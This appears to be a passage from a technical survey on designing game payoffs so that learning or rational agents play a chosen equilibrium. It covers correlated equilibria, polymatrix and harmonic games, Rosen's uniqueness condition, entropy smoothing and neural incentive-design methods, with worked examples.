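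Monderer and Tennenholtz offer two ways around this. In the first, the party sees each agent's probabilities, as a system administrator could by reading the programs that users submit. Payments can then depend on those probabilities, and the party can implement any mixed equilibrium at zero cost. In the second, the party sees only actions. It sends private advice drawn from the target, as in Zhang and colleagues' steering method, and promises a large payment to any agent that obeys when someone else does not.

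They set the payment for the second method at 2M + 1, where M is the largest absolute payoff, which is too small. In matching pennies, the payment is 3. Suppose Column ignores its advice and always shows heads, and Row is advised to show tails. Column has disobeyed with probability 1/2, so Row expects −1 + 3/2 = 1/2 from obeying but would earn 1 by showing heads. A payment of 4M + 1 is always enough.

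Even then, universal obedience is not the only Nash equilibrium of the game with advice. The party pays nothing when everyone obeys, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring its advice and always playing one action from its support. Obeying is still optimal for the others. Monderer and Tennenholtz rule out this outcome by assuming that agents avoid dominated strategies. The steering method's small bonus for obedience rules it out without that assumption.

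A designer who can read the agents' programs therefore keeps independent randomization, while one who sends private advice gives it up because the agents no longer produce the randomness.

### Leading learners to one joint action

Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, drop the assumption that agents know the payoffs. Their agents use no-regret rules and see only their own payoff after each round. The designer picks a pure joint action as the target and leaves its payoffs unchanged, so the designer no longer has to change any payoffs once the agents play it. At every other joint action, the designer sets the payoffs so that each agent's target action is better than any other by a fixed margin.

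One of their test games is the volunteer's dilemma with three agents. Volunteers earn 0. An agent that does not volunteer earns 1 if somebody else does and loses 10 if nobody does. In every pure equilibrium some agents free-ride, but the designer wants everyone to volunteer.

| Volunteers among the other two | Payoff from volunteering | Payoff from not volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0 (unchanged) | −2/3 (was 1) |
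| **1** | 1/3 (was 0) | −1/3 (was 1) |
| **0** | 2/3 (was 0) | −10 (unchanged) |

Volunteering is now better by at least 2/3 in every row. Each round an agent doesn't volunteer therefore adds at least 2/3 to its regret, so an agent whose regret grows like √T can decline to volunteer in only about √T of T rounds. In simulations, all three agents volunteered in 60% of rounds over a run of 10,000 and in 98% over a run of 10 million. The average change per round to the payoffs the agents actually received fell from 0.98 to 0.05.

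The method needs some room between the target's payoffs and the limits on payoffs. When there is none, Ma and colleagues start from a game that has room and gradually shift it towards the target's original payoffs. The number of rounds that miss the target and the total cost then grow like T^(3/4) for the learning rule they tested. For games where only a few payoffs make sense, such as a win, a draw or a loss, they draw the highest or lowest payoff at random, with probabilities that give the right average. In rock-paper-scissors with a pure target, the gradual method and its randomized version both reached the target in 88% of 10 million rounds.

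This designer can change the game every round, but drawing a new target each time would not hold the agents to a mix if they do not see the result of the draw, because they would respond to average payoffs. Under the basic design, one action's average advantage over another is the margin multiplied by the difference between their probabilities of being the target. Each agent would therefore settle on the action that the designer draws most often. If two actions were equally likely to be drawn, their average payoffs would tie, and nothing would keep the agent at an even mix.

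### Choosing payoffs from a short list

Han and colleagues also install pure targets, but they require every payoff to come from a finite list, such as letter grades or whole-number wages. In a two-agent zero-sum game, the target cell's payoff must be higher than the rest of its column, so that Row stays, and lower than the rest of its row, so that Column stays. This requires at least three values, and three are always enough. In a general-sum game with any number of agents, two values are enough, because each agent can get the higher one for its target action and the lower one for any other action.

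The list makes it easier to find the solution that changes the payoffs least. For a zero-sum game, the algorithm tries each listed value in the target cell. With that value fixed, the best choice for every other entry is the listed value nearest its original payoff if the constraints allow it, and otherwise the listed value just below or just above the target cell's. Dynamic programming carries the running totals of these changes from one trial to the next instead of rebuilding the table. For a given target and list, the running time grows in proportion to the number of payoffs.

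Suppose Row's payoffs are 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 0 in the bottom row, the target is the top-left cell, and the allowed payoffs are −1, 0, 1 and 2. Row's payoff in the target ties with the one in the cell below. The designer can raise the target payoff to 1 or lower the one below it to −1, and either option changes one payoff by 1. The gap between neighbouring allowed values replaces the margin that unrestricted payoffs require, so the answer is exact.

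For general-sum games, the same routine runs separately for each agent and each combination of the other agents' actions. It finds the minimum-cost game in which every agent has a strictly dominant target action. An example in the paper shows that this cost can be higher than a unique equilibrium requires.

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: bottom** | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |

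Column always prefers left, so top-left is the only equilibrium. But top is not strictly dominant, because Row's actions tie when Column plays right. If payoffs must be whole numbers, removing the tie means changing a payoff by 1, even though the original game already had the equilibrium the designer wanted.

This method can target only pure equilibria, which involve no randomness. Even a short list of payoff values can produce a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, as matching pennies does with 1 and −1. The algorithm is fast because a pure target requires only separate comparisons between payoffs, whereas the indifference conditions of a mixed target link many payoffs together.

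### Which distributions can be strict

McMahan and colleagues keep randomness but let a mediator supply it. They ask which distributions over joint actions can be strict equilibria of some game. Besides Nash and correlated equilibria, they consider coarse correlated equilibria, in which an agent must decide whether to follow the mediator's recommendation or commit to its own strategy before hearing that recommendation.

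The answer depends on what an agent learns about the other agents' actions from its recommendation. Let σ_ij be the distribution of the other agents' actions given that the mediator tells agent i to play action j.

| Type of strict equilibrium | Condition on the distribution |
|---|---|
| **Nash** | Every agent has only one action in its support |
| **Correlated** | For every agent, any two recommendations j and k have different σ_ij and σ_ik |
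| **Coarse correlated** | For every agent with more than one possible recommendation, at least two have different distributions |

The condition for correlated equilibria follows from two requirements. Agent i must expect to earn more from j than from k when j is recommended, and more from k than from j when k is recommended. No payoffs can meet both requirements if the agent expects the same behaviour from the others after either recommendation.

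When the agents' draws are independent, an agent learns nothing about the others' draws from its own recommendation, so all of its distributions σ_ij are the same. An independent stochastic joint policy therefore fails all three conditions. General-sum payoffs, extra agents and a trusted mediator do not change this.

For any distribution that passes the second or third condition, McMahan and colleagues give payoffs that work:

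u_i(j, a_{−i}) = σ_ij(a_{−i}) / ‖σ_ij‖,

where ‖σ_ij‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Each action thus pays most against the behaviour that its recommendation predicts. An agent that hears j and plays k instead loses ‖σ_ij‖(1 − cos θ) on average, where θ is the angle between σ_ij and σ_ik as vectors. This is positive whenever the two distributions differ.

For example, suppose three radios share a channel, and in each round exactly one should transmit, each with probability 1/3. When a radio's signal is "transmit", both others will wait, and when it is "wait", exactly one of the others will transmit, each with probability 1/2. These two distributions of the others' actions differ, so the formula applies and gives every radio the following payoffs.

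| | Both others wait | One other transmits | Both others transmit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transmit** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Wait** | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

If the other radios follow their instructions, a radio told to transmit earns 1 by transmitting and 0 by waiting, and a radio told to wait earns 0.71 by waiting and 0 by transmitting. The distribution is therefore a strict correlated equilibrium.

Each radio transmits a third of the time, as it would if all three randomized independently with probability 1/3, but independent radios would produce exactly one transmission in only 4/9 of rounds. The correlation helps radios share a channel, but it could be a serious problem for guards who are supposed to be unpredictable, because anyone who sees one guard's choice learns something about the others'.

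Coarse correlated equilibria allow more distributions but control behaviour less tightly. Suppose one agent is told to play A or B when the other is about to play left, and C when the other is about to play right. This can be a strict coarse correlated equilibrium, since committing to A in advance would be a mistake whenever the recommendation is C. It cannot be a strict correlated equilibrium, because the agent learns the same thing about the other's play from hearing A as from hearing B, and so no payoffs can make it strictly prefer A in the first case and B in the second. If the agent can wait for its recommendation before choosing, the designer therefore cannot firmly control how often it plays A and how often it plays B.

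### How much deviating can cost

Agents may ignore small losses, so a designer may want every deviation to lower the deviating agent's payoff by more than some amount ε. No design can achieve this for all deviations, because an agent that follows the target 99% of the time loses only 1% of what it would lose by never following it. For Nash and correlated equilibria, McMahan and colleagues therefore count only deviations that never use the target or recommended action. If payoffs must lie between −b and b, ε can then be any amount below 2b for a pure Nash target. The designer sets the payoff to b for the target action and −b for the others.

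One could restrict deviations further, counting only those that use actions outside the target's support. Any quasi-strict mixed equilibrium would then qualify as strict, but the agents would have no incentive to keep to the target probabilities.

For correlated equilibria, McMahan and colleagues' construction guarantees a margin of b times the smallest value of ‖σ_ij‖(1 − cos θ). A larger margin is possible in the radio example, where the construction gives 0.71b, but assigning a payoff of b to each action where the table has a positive number and −b elsewhere gives 2b.

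The smaller of the margins for recommendations j and k is at most 2b times the total variation distance between σ_ij and σ_ik, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. To see why, let d be agent i's advantage from playing j over k against each combination of the others' actions. The two margins add up to the sum of (σ_ij − σ_ik) × d over those combinations, and d always lies between −2b and 2b.

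Because of this limit, a designer can come as close to independence as desired, but the incentive to obey shrinks toward zero as the distribution gets closer. In the family of distributions described earlier for three agents, each joint action has probability (1 + k)/8 if an even number of agents play their second actions and (1 − k)/8 otherwise. The total variation distance is k, for k between 0 and 1, so the margin is at most 2bk. The designer can reach this limit by giving everyone a payoff of b when an even number play their second actions and −b when an odd number do. With k = 0.01, the distribution is very close to an independent even mix, but disobeying lowers an agent's expected payoff by only 0.02b. The general construction guarantees an even smaller margin, about 0.0001b.

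### Finding the cheapest payoffs, in one step or several

Checking whether a distribution can be a strict coarse correlated equilibrium takes time proportional to n times the number of joint actions. For correlated equilibria, the time also grows with the number of actions per agent, because the algorithm compares every pair of recommendations. The payoff formula then gives a working game immediately.

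The designer finds the game by solving a linear program that minimises either the one-time cost or the forever cost. If there is no original game to preserve, the designer can instead maximise the agents' total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off agent. For correlated equilibria, the program has one constraint for each agent, recommendation and alternative action, requiring that switching to the alternative lower the agent's expected payoff by at least a small amount ι. The program works for general-sum games with any number of agents because it does not have to rule out other equilibria, but its size grows exponentially with the number of agents.

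In a Markov game, it is enough for the target to meet the relevant condition in every state at every step. McMahan and colleagues set each immediate reward to the payoff they want in the one-step game minus what the agent expects to earn later, so the later payoffs cancel out and the agent faces the intended one-step game. Keeping expected later payoffs within b/2 in absolute value leaves another b/2 for current incentives, so no reward exceeds the bound b. The margin they can guarantee falls in proportion to the number of steps.

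Solving one linear program that covers the whole game gives the cheapest rewards, as in the 2024 zero-sum algorithm. Working backwards from the last step can give more expensive rewards, or find no solution when one exists. If the target correlates the agents' actions, the mediator must send fresh recommendations in every state where the agents have to randomize.

### Strict does not mean unique

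A strict equilibrium gives each agent a reason to comply if the others do, but it does not prevent the agents from playing some other joint policy. In the radio game, each of the three joint actions with exactly one transmitter is a strict Nash equilibrium. If one radio always transmits and the other two always wait, any radio does worse by changing its action alone. But the game also has an equilibrium in which each radio transmits independently with probability √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

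A strict correlated equilibrium that involves chance cannot be unique. Disobeying any recommendation lowers an agent's expected payoff, so obeying remains optimal if the designer shifts the probabilities slightly. Every nearby distribution over the same joint actions is therefore also a strict correlated equilibrium. For example, the radios would also obey a mediator who chose them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. In a unique stochastic Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the agents' responses to each other determine the probabilities.

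McMahan and colleagues reply that the designer can recommend a joint policy when releasing the game. The agents check that it is a strict equilibrium, and each then has only one rational choice. The reply is reasonable for a government that publishes road tolls along with suggested routes. But it assumes that every agent believes the others will follow the recommendation, and strictness alone does not establish that belief.

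The belief is hardest to justify when another equilibrium pays every agent more. In the game that pays b for an even number of second actions, the nearly independent distribution with k = 0.01 gives each agent 0.01b on average. Each of the four pure joint actions with an even number of second actions is a strict equilibrium that pays everyone b, a hundred times as much. Agents who read the payoff table would have good reason to agree on one of those. An attacker who has secretly altered the payoffs cannot make an announcement without revealing the attack. Uniqueness is still useful to the designer in both cases.

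### Requiring every equilibrium to be acceptable

A designer may not need a single equilibrium if all the equilibria are good enough. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019), in *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, study this kind of design for agents that act simultaneously and move through a finite set of states forever. In each state, every agent receives a whole-number payoff, and agents care about their long-run average payoff. The designer has a fixed budget for adding whole-number subsidies to particular agents' payoffs in particular states.

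The designer states the goal in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events unfold over time. In "weak implementation", at least one Nash equilibrium must satisfy this specification. In "strong implementation", an equilibrium must exist and every equilibrium must satisfy it.

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, illustrate the difference with two robots on a grid three squares wide and two squares high. Each robot travels back and forth between opposite corners. A move costs 1, reaching the next corner earns 3, and the trip takes two moves through either of the two middle squares. Both routes give an average payoff of 1/2, so the robots are in equilibrium whether they use different middle squares or keep meeting in the same one. The original game therefore passes the weak test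 for avoiding repeated collisions but fails the strong one. The designer can use extra rewards to steer the robots onto routes where they don't collide.

Strong implementation has manageable complexity because the agents' strategies are deterministic machines with finite memory. Whether a repeating path through the states can be an equilibrium depends on the payoff each agent could guarantee itself by leaving the path if all the others then tried to minimize that payoff. An algorithm can therefore examine paths through a finite graph instead of solving polynomial equations for probabilities.

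With linear temporal logic, a standard language for such specifications, strong and weak implementation are both PSPACE-complete, as is checking whether a given system satisfies a specification. With a more restricted language called GR(1), weak implementation is NP-complete, while strong implementation is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that an NP procedure could solve if it could also get instant answers to other NP problems. Strong implementation is harder here because the designer needs a subsidy scheme under which every equilibrium is acceptable.

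In this setting, a specification can require a robot to keep using both routes, but it cannot require the robot to choose between them unpredictably or with probability 1/2. Matching pennies, played forever by deterministic machines with finite memory, has no equilibrium, because whichever machine one agent uses, the other could work out its next move and win every round.

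## Games built or smoothed for uniqueness, and numerical search for payoffs, 1965 to 2026

A designer who wants agents to keep randomising independently can restrict the structure of the game, rely on noise in the agents' choices, or use a program to search for suitable payoffs. Only restricting the structure guarantees that the target joint policy is the game's unique Nash equilibrium.

### Joining small games

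If two groups of agents play separate games that don't affect each other, every equilibrium of the combined game consists of one equilibrium from each game. The combined game therefore has a unique equilibrium if each part does. This covers every fully mixed target whose agents can be divided into groups that each satisfy the inequality on support sizes. Two-action agents can always be divided this way, into pairs plus one trio if their number is odd.

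Orzech and Rinard point out that their three-agent game with irrational probabilities extends in this way to five or more agents, but not to four. The fourth agent would be alone, and a lone agent cannot have a mix as its only optimum. Two extra agents are no problem, because they can copy an existing one. If agents 4 and 5 are to copy agent 1, their advantages from their first actions can be

f_4 = x_5 − x_1 and f_5 = x_1 − x_4.

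If agent 1 mixes, x_4 must equal x_1, for the same reason as in the earlier six-agent game with agents that copy agent 1. Agent 4 is then indifferent, so x_5 must equal x_1 too.

Here agents 4 and 5 respond to agent 1, which ignores them. One-way influence of this kind is always safe. In equilibrium the first group plays its target, so the second group faces fixed average payoffs, and only the game with those averages needs a unique equilibrium. Suppose agent 2's slope towards agent 3 is 1 when agent 1 plays its first action and −2 when it plays its second, while agent 3's slope towards agent 2 is always 1. If agent 1 mixes evenly, agent 2's average slope is −1/2. The product of the slopes is negative, so agents 2 and 3 have one equilibrium, although they would have three if agent 1 always played its first action. (Agent 1 needs a partner of its own to hold it at an even mix.)

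Joined games also have fewer payoffs to specify. Thirty agents with two actions each have about 32 billion payoffs in a full table, but only 120 if they play in pairs. But to convert a game in which everyone affects everyone into this form, the designer has to cancel many influences between groups.

### Zero-sum polymatrix games

In a zero-sum polymatrix game, each agent's payoff is a sum over two-agent games in which it uses the same action, and all the agents' payoffs add to zero at every joint action. To find equilibria, Cai and colleagues' linear program chooses policies x_1, …, x_n and numbers w_1, …, w_n to

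minimise w_1 + … + w_n, subject to w_i ≥ u_i(a, x_{−i}) for every agent i and action a.

The constraints are linear because agent i's payoff is a sum over the other agents and never multiplies two of their probabilities. Each w_i is at least what agent i's best action earns, which is at least what its policy earns. The policies earn zero in total, so the w_i sum to at least zero. The w_i sum to zero when every agent plays a best reply, so the optimal policies are the equilibria.

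The set of equilibria is therefore convex. If a second equilibrium existed anywhere, a line segment of equilibria would connect it to the target, so a designer can test for all other equilibria by testing only close to the target, as in two-agent zero-sum games.

The zero-sum requirement has a price, which shows up with three agents and two actions each. Let g_ij be the slope of agent i's advantage with respect to x_j. For the total payoff to stay at zero, g_ji must equal −g_ij. Writing a, b and c for g_12, g_13 and g_23, and d_i for x_i − t_i, the advantages are

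- f_1 = a·d_2 + b·d_3
- f_2 = −a·d_1 + c·d_3
- f_3 = −b·d_1 − c·d_2.

All three are zero whenever (d_1, d_2, d_3) is a multiple of (c, −b, a). A line of equilibria therefore runs through the target for any slopes, so no zero-sum polymatrix game can isolate a fully mixed target for three two-action agents. This happens because any matrix with g_ji = −g_ij is singular if its size is odd. With more actions, the size of the matrix is the total number of free probabilities, Σ(m_i − 1), which must be even for the game to isolate a fully mixed target.

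This condition and the inequality on support sizes are together sufficient. If both hold, the designer can pair every free probability with one that belongs to another agent. For a pair made up of agent i's action k and agent j's action l, let agent i receive

(1 if i plays k, otherwise 0, minus t_i(k)) × (1 if j plays l, otherwise 0, minus t_j(l)),

and let agent j lose the same amount. Agent i is then indifferent between action k and its one unpaired action only if agent j plays l with its target probability. Every free probability is fixed in this way, and convexity excludes equilibria elsewhere.

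| Actions per agent, all used | Some game | Some zero-sum polymatrix game | Separate two-agent games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2, 2, 2** | yes | no | no |
| **3, 2, 2** | yes | yes | no |
| **2, 2, 2, 2** | yes | yes | yes |
| **3, 2, 2, 2** | yes | no | no |
| **3, 3, 2, 2** | yes | yes | yes |
| **4, 2, 2** | no | no | no |

Within this class, the 2024 method of relaxing and perturbing works again for fully mixed targets. The designer uses a linear program to find the zero-sum polymatrix game that has the target as an equilibrium and changes the original payoffs least, then adds a small random multiple of the paired game just described. As before, this makes the target the unique equilibrium with probability 1. If every pairwise game is zero-sum, twenty agents with two actions each need 190 two-by-two tables with 760 numbers in all, compared with about 21 million payoffs in a full table.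 The change is guaranteed to be near-minimal only within this class, and if the original game is far outside it, a much smaller change of another kind may be enough.

These games also suit learning agents. Average payoffs over time depend only on the other agents' average policies, again because no probabilities are multiplied. If every agent's average regret is at most ε, the agents' possible gains from deviating against the average policies add up to at most nε. The average policies of no-regret learners therefore converge to the target when it is the only equilibrium. They do not converge to the equilibrium in Jordan's three-agent game.

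### Harmonic games as a warning

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, split every finite game into three parts. They treat joint actions as points in a network and each agent's gain from switching alone as a flow between two points. The first part is a potential game, in which each of these gains equals the change in one function shared by all agents. The second is a harmonic game, in which the gains and losses from all single-agent switches add to zero at every joint action. The third does not affect incentives. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are harmonic games.

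In every harmonic game, it is an equilibrium for every agent to mix evenly over all its actions. If we fix agent i's action and sum the harmonic condition over all the others' actions, each switch by another agent appears once in each direction and cancels. The remaining terms imply that, when the others mix evenly, the fixed action earns the average of all agent i's actions. This holds for each of agent i's actions, so they all earn the same.

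A designer who wants even mixing might take this as a ready-made recipe. It nearly is for two agents with equally many actions, where Candogan and colleagues show that the even mix is the only equilibrium, apart from degenerate cases such as a table of zeros. With three agents it can fail badly. In their road-sharing example, agent 1 wants a road to itself, agent 2 wants to avoid agent 3, and agent 3 wants to follow agent 2. In the harmonic part of this game, the advantages of the first road are

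- f_1 = 2 − 2x_2 − 2x_3
- f_2 = 2x_1 − 2x_3
- f_3 = 2x_1 + 2x_2 − 2.

For any z between 0 and 1, setting x_1 = x_3 = z and x_2 = 1 − z makes every player indifferent. So the even mix is one of infinitely many equilibria, two of which are pure.

The even mix is never the only equilibrium of a harmonic game with three agents and two actions each. With y_i = 2x_i − 1, the harmonic condition makes y_1f_1 + y_2f_2 + y_3f_3 equal to zero for all policies. So if two agents are indifferent and the third is not mixing evenly, the third is also indifferent. This leaves only two conditions on the three probabilities, so a curve of equilibria passes through the even mix. With four agents, a harmonic game can have a unique equilibrium, as it does when the game consists of two separate games of matching pennies.

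### Rosen's condition and why payoff tables fail it

J. B. Rosen gave the best-known general condition for a unique equilibrium in 1965. It applies to concave games, in which each agent picks a point x_i from a closed, bounded and convex set, and its payoff is concave in x_i when the others' choices are fixed. Choose a positive weight r_i for each agent, and let G(x) list the weighted slopes r_i ∂u_i/∂x_i, each taken with respect to the agent's own choice. The equilibrium is unique if

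(x − y) · (G(y) − G(x)) > 0 for all x ≠ y.

To prove uniqueness, suppose x and y are different equilibria. No player at x can gain by moving towards y, so (y − x) · G(x) ≤ 0. Likewise, (x − y) · G(y) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities contradicts the condition. In practice, one checks that J + Jᵀ is negative definite everywhere, where J is the matrix of derivatives of G and Jᵀ is its transpose.

Strategies in these games are typically quantities, such as effort or consumption, and diminishing returns give the payoffs their curvature. Studies of contests, conflict networks and neighbourhood energy use cite a 1980 follow-up, *Note on Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*.

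A finite game is also a concave game if we treat the agents' probabilities as their choices, but it can never meet the strict condition. An agent's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so its slope doesn't change when only those probabilities change. If x and y differ only in agent i's policy, the left-hand side is therefore zero. The matrix test fails for the same reason. The diagonal entries of J are all zero because they are second derivatives of payoffs with respect to an agent's own probabilities. The trace of J + Jᵀ is therefore zero, and since its eigenvalues add up to the trace, they cannot all be negative.

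Weakening ">" to "≥" in Rosen's condition admits only the familiar zero-sum polymatrix games, up to a rescaling of each agent's payoffs and terms that don't affect incentives. The weaker condition requires J + Jᵀ to have no positive eigenvalues, and since its diagonal is zero, the whole matrix must be zero. After weighting, agent i's influence on agent j must therefore be the exact opposite of agent j's influence on agent i. With three or more agents, the advantages also cannot contain products of probabilities. A game like the three-agent ring game with one negative slope has a unique equilibrium but satisfies neither form of Rosen's condition.

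### Adding noise or an entropy bonus

The missing curvature appears if agents value randomness for its own sake. Add to each agent's payoff a bonus τH(x_i), where H(x_i) = −Σ x_i(a) ln x_i(a) is the entropy of its policy and τ sets the strength. The best reply is then always mixed, with probabilities proportional to exp(u_i(a, x_{−i})/τ). For an agent with two actions,

x_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−f_i/τ)).

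The same formula describes agents who see each action's payoff with a certain kind of random error and pick the action that looks best. In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey introduced equilibria among such agents, which they called quantal response equilibria.

With two actions, the bonus adds −τ/(x_i(1 − x_i)) to agent i's diagonal entry in J, which is never above −4τ. If payoffs lie between −b and b, the other n − 1 entries in the row are at most 4b in size. J + Jᵀ is therefore negative definite if

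τ > (n − 1)b,

and the smoothed game then has exactly one equilibrium, whatever the payoffs are.

Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. This game has three Nash equilibria: both play their first action, both play their second, or both mix evenly. Subtracting 1/2 from every payoff changes no incentives and gives b = 1/2, so by the bound, the smoothed game has one equilibrium when τ is above 1/2. The bound is sharp here. At τ = 1/4 the smoothed game still has three equilibria, in which each agent plays its first action with the same probability of 0.979, 0.5 or 0.021.

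Smoothing makes the design almost trivial, because the agents no longer have to be indifferent. To get probability t_i, the designer only has to make agent i's advantage equal to τ ln(t_i/(1 − t_i)). The advantage can be constant whatever the other agents do, and then the smoothed equilibrium is unique for every positive τ. The following payoffs produce the target (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) with τ = 1.

| | Target | Advantage of first action | Best action without the bonus | Gain from always playing it |
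|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 0.3 | −0.85 | second | 0.25 |
| **Agent 2** | 0.6 | 0.41 | first | 0.16 |
| **Agent 3** | 0.8 | 1.39 | first | 0.28 |

As the last two columns show, without the bonus every agent has a dominant pure action, so the target is not a Nash equilibrium. An agent with m actions can gain up to τ ln m in payoff, not counting the bonus, by leaving a smoothed equilibrium. With two actions and τ just above (n − 1)b, that limit is about 0.69(n − 1)b. For four or more agents, this exceeds 2b, the largest gain possible in any game with these payoffs, so when τ is large enough to guarantee uniqueness, the limit no longer ensures that the smoothed equilibrium is near a Nash equilibrium.

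The designer also has to know τ. If agent 3's advantage is 1.39, it plays its first action with probability 0.94 when its τ is 0.5 and 0.67 when its τ is 2. A designer who can observe probabilities could replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for deviating from the target mix. A target that satisfies the indifference conditions is an equilibrium with or without the penalty, but the penalty is needed to rule out other equilibria.

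Adding noise is more attractive when the game already has the right equilibrium. In a ring game with an odd number of negative slopes, following the smoothed best replies once around the ring gives a decreasing function of x_1, which has exactly one fixed point. The smoothed game therefore has one equilibrium for every τ, and that equilibrium approaches the target as τ falls to zero. Noise can also stop the cycling. In Jordan's game, agents who move gradually towards their smoothed best replies settle at the even mix if they start near it and τ is above 1/4.

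### Searching with a pretrained equilibrium network

Numerical methods adjust payoffs step by step to reduce the designer's loss. Each step needs the gradient of that loss, which depends on how the equilibrium changes with the payoffs. According to *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, earlier gradient methods either differentiated the equilibrium conditions or traced the steps of an algorithm that converged to an equilibrium, and both relied on a unique Nash equilibrium. They therefore assume the property that a designer seeking uniqueness is trying to create.

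The gradient does not reveal when the assumption is false. Suppose a search starts from a ring game with slopes (1, 1, 1) and follows its mixed equilibrium while adjusting only the second actions' payoffs. The search can move that equilibrium to any fully mixed target and reach zero loss, but the game keeps its two pure equilibria throughout.

The 2026 paper avoids the problem by changing the solution concept. Its designer solves

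minimise the average of L(σ*, θ, ω) over problems ω, where σ* is an equilibrium of the game G(θ, ω).

Here ω describes one problem, such as a target or a set of costs, and θ stands for the weights of a neural network that turns ω into payoffs. The equilibrium σ* is an approximate correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no deviation gains more than ε = 0.01. These equilibria form a convex set, and the method always uses the unique one with the highest entropy. When ε is above zero, this equilibrium is differentiable with respect to the payoffs for almost all payoffs.

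Computing the derivative exactly would be slow, so a second network replaces the exact calculation. This network is trained beforehand to predict the highest-entropy equilibrium of any game up to a certain size. Its weights stay fixed while gradients pass back through it to the network that generates the payoffs, which takes time proportional to the number of joint actions.

All the experiments involve two agents. In the one closest to this report's subject, the target is a random distribution over joint actions, and the goal is to find payoffs whose highest-entropy equilibrium matches it. Games range from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 actions, with eight targets per size, and training took about six hours on one graphics processor. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target, a measure of difference that is zero for a perfect match. A game with constant payoffs, whose highest-entropy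 equilibrium is uniform, scores 0.400.

| | Judged by the prediction network | Judged by an exact solver | Exact solver, after further local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlated** | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| **Coarse correlated** | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.028 |

For correlated equilibria, the true mismatch is about three times the prediction network's estimate. The gap is also large in the other two tasks. In one, an employer who sees only the outcome of joint work offers payments to two workers. For correlated equilibria, the average improvement in the employer's payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.05 under the exact solver, and the share of cases in which the payments do no harm falls from 79% to 52%. In the other, taxes steer two jobs among up to 12 machines to shorten the time until the last machine finishes. The average reduction falls from 0.339 to 0.096. The paper suggests that the payoff generator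 may be exploiting the prediction network's errors, and that training the two together could help.

More accurate predictions would not make the equilibrium unique, because the loss depends on only one selected equilibrium and does not penalize the others. For example, if the target is an even, independent mix, a payoff table of zeros matches it perfectly, even though every joint policy is an equilibrium of that game. During training, a penalty pushes payoffs towards a standard size, which discourages a table of zeros but not other equilibria. The paper notes that the highest-entropy choice is never the most optimistic one for an employer whose payoff is linear in the distribution, but this does not protect the employer from the worst equilibrium.

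The exponential growth in joint actions also limits how many agents the method can handle. Earlier prediction networks had handled three agents with 16 actions each. The paper proposes using polymatrix games to handle more agents.

### Treating many agents as a crowd

Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, avoid the exponential growth by assuming that the agents are interchangeable. Each agent's reward depends on its own state and action and on the distribution of everyone's states and actions. With N agents, the designer's problem is to choose parameters θ that

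maximise G(θ, π_1, …, π_N), where (π_1, …, π_N) is a Nash equilibrium of the game with parameters θ.

They replace the N agents with an infinite crowd in which everyone follows one policy π. If rewards and state changes vary smoothly enough with the crowd's distribution, an equilibrium policy of the crowd game is nearly an equilibrium for N agents. The bounds on the largest gain from deviating and on any shortfall in the designer's objective both shrink like 1/√N. Corecco and colleagues prove the same rate for a class of auctions in which a slightly higher bid can turn a loser into a winner.

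To find an equilibrium, their algorithm keeps a score ζ for each action, plays actions with probability proportional to exp(ζ), and repeats the update

ζ ← (1 − ητ)ζ + ηq,

where q is the action's current long-run payoff, η is the step size and τ is the weight of an entropy bonus. At a fixed point ζ = q/τ, which is the smoothed best reply from before. The designer's gradient comes from running T updates forwards and then working backwards through them. Storing only some of the intermediate scores and recomputing the rest cuts the memory needed from an amount proportional to T to one proportional to √T. In an auction with 25 rounds, the method used 826 MiB, compared with 16,960 MiB for ordinary backpropagation, which ran out of memory at 50 rounds.

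Corecco and colleagues define the design problem "ignoring multiplicities", and their main result about gradients is local. It assumes that the updates converge for all parameters near θ and that a matrix describing how payoffs respond to the scores has all its eigenvalues below τ in size. The computed gradients then approach those of a path of equilibria near the current one. This does not establish that the equilibrium is unique, as a crowd version of the matching example shows. Suppose each action's payoff is the share of the crowd that chooses it, and τ is 1/4. The smoothed equilibria again have 97.9%, 50% or 2.1% of the crowd playing the first action. At both 97.9% and 2.1%, the relevant eigenvalue is about 0.04, well below 1/4, so the gradient is reliable. The starting scores determine which of these two equilibria the algorithm finds.

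A large enough τ would remove the extra equilibria. In the matching example, τ has to reach 1/2, but the auction experiments use τ = 0.001 with rewards of ordinary size.

The method found good designs in experiments. In a simulated beach, people move along a line of spots, wanting to be near a bar but away from each other, and the algorithm learns fees of up to 1/2 per spot that spread them out more evenly. In the main auctions, bidders choose among 100 possible bids over four or five rounds, and a network with about 200,000 parameters sets prices and decides how many goods to sell in each round. The learned rules earned more than both a first-price auction, where winners pay what they bid, and rules found by gradient-free search. With only about 100 bidders, revenue was already very close to the crowd prediction. In a first-price auction with 1,000 bidders, a reinforcement learner playing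 against 999 bidders who followed the equilibrium policy could not find a better policy, which is evidence that the policy they followed is an equilibrium but not that it is the only one.

A crowd game with one equilibrium may not determine what each agent does. Suppose agents choose between two equally good beach spots and dislike company. An infinite crowd has one equilibrium, with half at each spot. With ten agents, it is an equilibrium for each to choose a spot with equal probability, but so is each of the 252 ways to assign five agents to each spot. These assignments are strict equilibria because any agent who moves joins a larger group. They are acceptable if the designer only wants both spots used equally, but not if each agent must be unpredictable.
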